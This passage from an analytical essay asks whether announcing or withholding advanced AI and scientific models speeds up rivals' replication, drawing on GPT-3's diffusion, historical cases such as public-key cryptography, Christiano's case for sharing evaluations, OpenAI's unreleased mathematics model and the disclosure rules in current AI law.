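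Other companies also released reasoning models that winter: Alibaba in November, Google in December, and the Chinese company Moonshot on the same day as DeepSeek. We would expect this cluster under either explanation, because the companies would finish at about the same time whether they were all responding to o1 or all working from the same published research.

### How GPT-3 spread

The most systematic attempt to estimate the effect of an AI announcement concerns GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. For each model, Cottier recorded or estimated when the developer finished it, how much computing and how many people it needed, and what helped or hindered the project.

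Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, after 7 months, while Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to reproduce GPT-3, took 23 months. In replies to readers, he said he should probably have flagged a doubt about whether OPT-175B counted as a successful replication. He also accepted that OpenAI had kept improving GPT-3, so a model could match the 2020 version and still be worse than the one customers were using in 2022.

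DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but published nothing about it for a year, so to outsiders the lag looked more like 18 months. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months earlier. Replication lags calculated from announcements can therefore be much too long, and the error will be greatest for companies that wait longest to publish.

Lack of computing power was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by lack of skilled staff. Among the things that helped, Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. However, a laboratory that already has the money, data and engineers can respond to an existence proof at once. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google were in this position, and lacked only an appreciation of how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size.

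Most of the excitement came some weeks after OpenAI published its paper, when people with access to the model began posting its outputs on Twitter. OpenAI had kept the paper restrained to avoid hype. The paper already contained the scores and much of the method, but a poem or working code could impress readers who had taken little notice of a table.

To estimate the counterfactual lag, Cottier asked when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3. He combined three estimates. The average trend in training computation pointed to 25 months after GPT-3's publication, and a version of the trend that allowed for unusually large projects pointed to 2 months after. A researcher at another laboratory said GPT-3 had pushed rivals forward by about a year. Cottier weighted these estimates at 30, 50 and 20 per cent respectively and concluded that GPT-3 had come 11 months early. The estimates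 are so far apart that the result depends heavily on the weights, and the right weights cannot be calculated.

He guesses that without the publication of GPT-3 and the research behind it, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. He makes the same guess for how much knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google. Without that knowledge, by his estimate, DeepMind would have finished Gopher 13 months after GPT-3's publication instead of 7, with a range of 8 to 25 months. He couldn't tell whether the speed-up came from the paper, the publicity that followed or what staff at one company had heard from friends at another.

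Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said that colleagues had begun building larger language models soon after he arrived, but that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". This is better evidence than most, because it comes from someone inside the rival lab and separates the start of the work from its later growth. DeepMind would have built something like Gopher anyway, but it probably did so sooner because of GPT-3.

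These estimates depend on one researcher's judgement, as he acknowledges. But six months is believable, and far less than the 23 months someone might credit to GPT-3 if they knew only that Meta set out to copy it. Meta's timing also fits the fall in training costs. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of what GPT-3's had cost two years earlier.

### The four-minute mile

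In May 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. People who believe in the power of existence proofs often cite him, but the record times don't support the popular story that everyone had thought this impossible and that dozens of runners did the same within a year.

| Date | Runner | World record for the mile |
|---|---|---|
| July 1933 | Jack Lovelock | 4:07.6 |
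| July 1945 | Gunder Hägg | 4:01.4 |
| 6 May 1954 | Roger Bannister | 3:59.4 |
| 21 June 1954 | John Landy | 3:58.0 |
| July 1957 | Derek Ibbotson | 3:57.2 |
| August 1958 | Herb Elliott | 3:54.5 |
| June 1967 | Jim Ryun | 3:51.1 |

The table leaves out several intermediate records. The mile record fell by about half a second a year between 1933 and 1945, and by slightly more between 1954 and 1967. By 1945 Hägg was within 1.5 seconds of four minutes, or less than 1 per cent of his time. Extrapolating from the earlier records would have given a mile under four minutes by about 1948. In the year after Bannister's run, only one other man ran a mile in under four minutes.

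The nine years in which nobody beat Hägg's mile time have a more ordinary explanation than a barrier in the runners' minds. The war had disrupted training and competition in most countries, and the Swedish authorities had banned Hägg and his great rival, Arne Andersson, for accepting money. The same explanation fits the record for 1,500 metres, a slightly shorter race with no famous barrier. Hägg ran 3:43.0 in 1944, two others equalled it, and nobody beat it until June 1954.

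John Landy is the best evidence for the popular story that Bannister's sub-four-minute mile made other runners believe they could do the same. Landy, an Australian, had run about 4:02 several times and reportedly compared the last two seconds to a brick wall. He ran 3:58.0 just 46 days after Bannister's race. Bannister's example may well have helped him, but Landy had already arranged to spend that summer racing in Scandinavia, where the track was faster and, in that race, a strong opponent ran close behind him. Like a laboratory's, his improvement could have come from more belief, better equipment or a competitor.

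### Evidence that would tell the two apart

The most useful fact is usually the date a rival started. If a project takes at least six months and the rival finishes two months after the announcement, it must have started before the announcement. It is harder to establish that a project started afterwards. OpenDDE's developers probably began their main training run after Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, but they may have planned it earlier, and R1 shows how much of a project can exist before the run that produces the final model. An investigator should therefore ask when the rival first assigned people to the problem, when it chose its method and when it reserved computing power, since an announcement can affect any of these without affecting the others.

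Internal documents can show what a rival intended before it heard the news. The Soviet bomb project requested more staff in May 1945, before Hiroshima, so the request can't have been adjusted to make the later expansion look planned. Budgets, project proposals and dated forecasts could provide similar evidence about an AI company. Interviews are less reliable, because a rival that wants to seem original will say it was nearly finished, while one that wants more money may say that the leader's success surprised it. AI companies rarely publish such documents, though courts and official inquiries sometimes force them to.

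Changes in hiring and computing can show a response even if nobody admits to one, but they need a comparison. Suppose a company has ten people working on mathematical reasoning and ten on speech. Three months after a competitor announces a success in reasoning, the company has thirty people on reasoning and fifteen on speech. Judging by the speech team, the reasoning team would have grown by about five people anyway. The other fifteen are the best estimate of the announcement's effect, as long as the two teams had been growing at the same rate before it. Outsiders could estimate these figures roughly from job advertisements.

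This would measure effort, but not whether the effort produced an earlier result. To test that, an investigator could compare announced capabilities with similar ones that their developers did not announce. The investigator could also run a small experiment, telling only some participants that a problem has a solution, though history occasionally provides a full-scale case.

In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a key. This gave his colleagues an existence proof but no practical method. They looked for one until November 1973, when Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. GCHQ did not make the work public until 1997.

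Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same general idea in the United States in November 1976. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks without knowing of his work. Their discovery came about three years and five months after his, which gives an observable counterfactual lag.

In the American case, outsiders found the method only five months after Diffie and Hellman published, whereas Ellis's colleagues had taken nearly four years. That fits the claim that announcements accelerate replication, because publication brought the problem to many more capable people. But Diffie and Hellman had published a practical technique of their own along with the general idea, which gave their readers more than Ellis could give his colleagues. An AI company that has kept a capability secret could provide a more recent comparison, but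 only if it eventually disclosed when it first had the capability.

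## Choices for a developer that withholds a scientific model

A company with a new scientific model can decide separately whom to tell, when, and how much, so it has more options than full publication or a long silence like GCHQ's.

| Choice | What rivals learn | What other people gain |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Nothing, unless the secret leaks or they notice a gap, as Flyorov did | Nothing |
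| Tell only governments or trusted defenders | Nothing at first, though a briefing may leak | The people briefed can prepare, but nobody else can check the claim |
| Announce late | The same as from an early announcement, after a longer wait | Less time to prepare |
| Announce in general terms | That the developer claims success | A warning they can't check |
| Publish scores | How good the model is said to be, and a number to beat | A rough idea of what to prepare for |
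| Publish outputs but not the model | That the results are real, if someone can check them | The outputs themselves |
| Give restricted access | Strengths, weaknesses and hints about the design | Independent tests and some use of the model |

A developer can combine these, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude Mythos Preview to everyone and gave access only to selected partners.

### Christiano's case for sharing

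Announcing a withheld model helps the public by letting regulators and defenders prepare and letting outside experts dispute the claimed capability. It also brings the developer credit, staff and investment, so the decision to announce is poor evidence that the developer weighed the public's interest.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the public benefits of sharing such information are much larger than the harm from speeding up rivals. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested language models for dangerous abilities. He wanted the team to publish its tests, its results and its impressions of what the models did well and badly, and even small design improvements that it couldn't easily separate from the results.

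He accepts that this information can speed up progress, because people who had underestimated the models may invest more and researchers may learn which weaknesses to work on. But he thinks the people pushing hardest already know what the models can do, and that shortages of chips and trained staff limit how much faster they can go. Governments and the public know much less, so they learn more from a published test. A developer that underestimates its own model may also guard it too loosely. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

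Christiano argues in part that accelerating AI now can slow progress later, because early investment uses up the easy improvements. He guesses that moving AI forward by one day today, by improving the software that lets language models act as agents, would slow later progress by half a day. He also guesses that an extra day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now. With those figures, the loss and the gain cancel. If later progress slowed by only a quarter of a day, an extra day then would have to be worth four days now to break even. Christiano is ambivalent about whether more investment now does net harm.

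The ratio of 5 to 10 rests on a guess, and he doesn't put a firm number on the benefits. His claim that insiders have little left to learn also seems at odds with Cottier's estimate that knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind's researchers, who were as expert as anyone, about six months. On the other hand, Christiano points out that several people independently discovered how to make GPT-3 reason in steps within two months of its release, which suggests that keeping such ideas secret would have gained little time.

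Applying his ratio to protein models would be a mistake. He was writing about the risk that AI might take over, and about general language models, which already attracted billions of dollars. A field with a few small teams may respond more strongly to news, because a little extra money makes more difference there. The benefit of warning people may also be smaller, since a regulator has little to prepare for when a model gets better at predicting antibodies. A model that could design toxins would be closer to the case he had in mind.

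### Training advanced AI in secret

A related dispute is about companies that might train very powerful AI in secret. Opponents of secrecy argue that rivals will race as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone, and that hostile governments will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy of that kind keeps a developer's own public uninformed and does little to stop its most dangerous rival. Some opponents want companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally.

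Their critics reply that the comparison works for governments with spies but less well for competing companies. Internal scores, access to models and employees' accounts could point a competitor towards the right line of research and help it raise money, and it could train its own model on the outputs. The counterargument is that people in the industry and their investors mostly know already, while everybody else can dismiss the same news as hype if it lacks a credible source.

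Whether to disclose depends largely on how much disclosure would speed up replication and on who learns from whom. If only the careful companies publish, the reckless ones get information without giving any up. That is a good reason to require every company to disclose instead of leaving it to the most conscientious, though a shared rule would still help competitors in countries that didn't adopt it.

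### What an announcement costs in lead time

Suppose rivals would match a model in 18 months if they heard nothing about it, and in 12 if they knew from the start that it existed. If the secret were certain to hold, announcing the model would shorten the developer's lead by six months. If there is an even chance that the secret would leak at once, silence gives an expected lead of 15 months, so announcing shortens it by only three.

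Suppose also that the capability is dangerous in the wrong hands and that defenders need nine months to prepare. If the developer announces, the defenders are ready three months before any rival arrives. If it stays silent and the secret doesn't leak, the defenders start preparing only when a rival appears in month 18, and they remain exposed for nine months. If the secret leaks, the outcome depends on who hears it. The table gives equal weight to a month of lead and a month of exposure.

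| | Leak reaches everyone | Leak reaches only rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead lost by announcing | 3 months | 3 months |
| Expected exposure avoided by announcing | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Preparation time above which announcing is better | 6 months | 3 months |

When a leak reaches everyone, defenders start work at once and an announcement would have changed nothing. The chance of a public leak therefore halves both the benefit and the harm of announcing, and doesn't affect which choice is better. The argument that a developer may as well announce because the news will get out anyway works only when the news would reach rivals but not defenders, as it did when Soviet spies reported on the bomb.

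Other assumptions can reverse the answer. If defenders could prepare in two months, or could not use a general warning, silence would be better in both columns. If rivals were already nearly certain, so that the news saved them one month instead of six, announcing would lose half a month, and even two months of preparation would justify it.

The value of the lead also matters. A company that earns money from being first may care far more about a three-month lead than about the risk to others. If a model mainly helps people find drugs, patients gain when rivals catch up, and only the developer loses.

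The developer could also delay the announcement. Suppose that news of the model always cuts rivals' remaining time by a third, for example from 18 months to 12. If the developer announces after four and a half months, rivals have 13.5 months of work left, which the news reduces to nine. Defenders get exactly the nine months they need, and the developer keeps six more weeks of lead than if it had announced at the start. This leaves no margin for error, because if rivals had secretly known about the model from the beginning, they would arrive in month 12, six weeks before the defenders were ready.

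A private briefing might work even better. If it raised the chance of an immediate leak from 50 to 75 per cent, the expected lead would be 13.5 months. The developer would lose one and a half months of lead instead of three, and defenders would still have all the time they needed. A developer should therefore try a briefing first if the people briefed can do the work quietly.

### Telling the defenders first

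Defenders can't quietly replace the world's encryption, because too many organisations use it. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American military and intelligence communications, called for an immediate move to newer encryption standards. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The agency didn't name the companies or the algorithms.

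The warning was useful without those details because the advice was the same whatever the weakness was. Organisations were advised to adopt standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and to build systems in which they can quickly swap one algorithm for another. Attackers learned that someone had found a weakness and could guess that it affected the older algorithms. But the NSA had been recommending the same change for some time, so the advice gave attackers only a faint hint about where to look.

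The secret had already begun to spread. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, lists reports from 28 November that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" AI laboratories held major results in cryptography. PJ Media's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reported that after the NSA's warning, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" and said he couldn't yet give all the details. A briefing that leads to a public call for action is hard to keep quiet, so its main value is the head start it gives the people who can act first.

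When a developer withholds a model, nobody else can judge how worried to be. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the significance of the findings was unclear, and quoted a joint statement by American agencies that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". An official also said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published two days earlier.

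Outsiders could judge Anthropic's discovery, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, because the company had published it. Independent cryptographers pointed out that it needed far more computing power than existing attacks that were already impractical. Members of their group had discussed the results at a private meeting in November, before the announcement. Private review followed by publication seems a good order when experts can assess a result within weeks and there is a workable way to share it privately, which was missing in the H5N1 dispute.

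### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model

OpenAI has published the outputs of a withheld model on a much larger scale. In May 2026 it shared a result found while testing an unreleased model, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. OpenAI's proof describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force and reaches unlimited speed in a finite time.

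According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour and the unusually strong performance of its new model led it to try all the open ones. The group of AI agents that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 running at once, and it produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. At a press conference reported in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the company said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

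The rumour was wrong. OpenAI later realised that it referred to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, who had solved related problems but not Navier–Stokes. Unlike the cold fusion claim, the rumour contributed to a real success.

OpenAI asked some agents to prove that the equations always behave and others to prove that they can fail, so it hadn't learned from the rumour which was true. It also needed little persuading that the problem was solvable. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem to fall. The rumour mostly gave OpenAI a reason to spend the money that week. The model had been in training only since 28 August, and the company would probably have tried it on famous problems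 before long, so the time saved may have been small.

Some information about the method may also have reached OpenAI. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI used the same broad approach as Buckmaster and Alpöge, one that Buckmaster said "almost nobody" was working on. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The same article warns that if everyone raced to finish other people's work based on rumours, mathematicians would have to keep their results secret until publication. An early hint can therefore speed up one result but, by encouraging secrecy, delay later ones.

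OpenAI said later in September that the model had solved more than 100 other open problems, but didn't say which. Mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim without proofs. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly.

A proof is unusually good evidence of what a withheld model can do, because experts can check it without the model, whereas checking a predicted protein structure takes an experiment. Some of OpenAI's proofs came in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean certificate, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly.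 OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs.

A Cambridge team found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, though the team's leader thinks the code does contain a solution. Even a correct proof doesn't show how the model found it. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model to replicate them.

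OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians before the October release. The group wanted companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed this advice only in part, supplying the prompts for just ten proofs.

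Such details help people judge a claim, but they also help competitors. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues very roughly value those three hours at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, a competitor could expect to pay between $400,000 and $4 million to try the whole list with a similar model. A research manager could take that figure to a funder, although it leaves out the cost of building the model.

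On 26 October OpenAI became more secretive again. It claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. This protects mathematicians from wasting months on a faulty proof, but until the release it leaves them with a claim they can't check.

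Competitors have also announced results, though there is no good evidence that OpenAI caused them. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says that Anthropic and Google had reported advances in mathematics by 8 September. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said shortly before the October release that its Muse Spark model, used through an ordinary chat window, had helped mathematicians solve five open problems.

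In late November, less than three months after OpenAI's first announcement, Alpöge claimed a proof, made with help from Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But Alpöge and Buckmaster had been using AI on hard problems before OpenAI's announcement, so parallel progress is the simplest explanation. Losing the race for Navier–Stokes may have made Alpöge or his employer more eager.

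### What the law requires

The main AI laws in force in late 2026 don't require a developer to announce a scientific capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report when it deploys such a model. The largest developers must also give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Act can therefore apply to an unreleased model, but these summaries don't go to the public.

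A protein model would fall outside the Act because it isn't built for general use, and probably also because it is too small. Even if every chip ran at a quadrillion operations per second, which is a generous assumption, OpenDDE's 414,000 GPU-hours of training would come to about 1.5 per cent of the Act's threshold. OpenAI's mathematics model is general-purpose and may well be large enough. But a proof about fluids poses no catastrophic risk, so OpenAI had no reason under the Act to report it.

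The European Union's AI Act also focuses on general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which can happen before release. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models made solely for scientific research. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to give the Commission a safety report by the time they put a model on the market. A company that keeps a model for its own use has few duties under either.

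Companies' own rules don't fill the gap. In September, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, though it was working on one (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). It is easier to write a rule for incidents than for capabilities, because everyone can agree that something has gone wrong.

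The best-known safeguards for biological models apply to a model's release, not its announcement. They limit who can download or query the model, or leave dangerous material out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. These measures affect what users can do with the model, but the developer must still decide whether to publish a score that might encourage someone else to build a similar model without the safeguards.

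The mathematicians' advice is the closest available guide for announcements, but it assumes that details are harmless. The developer of a model that could design toxins shouldn't publish its prompts, but it could let an independent laboratory test the model and publish the scores that regulators need. Isomorphic could have done this with IsoDDE, using unpublished protein structures. Its competitors would then have known whether the accuracy was real but learned almost nothing about how to achieve it.
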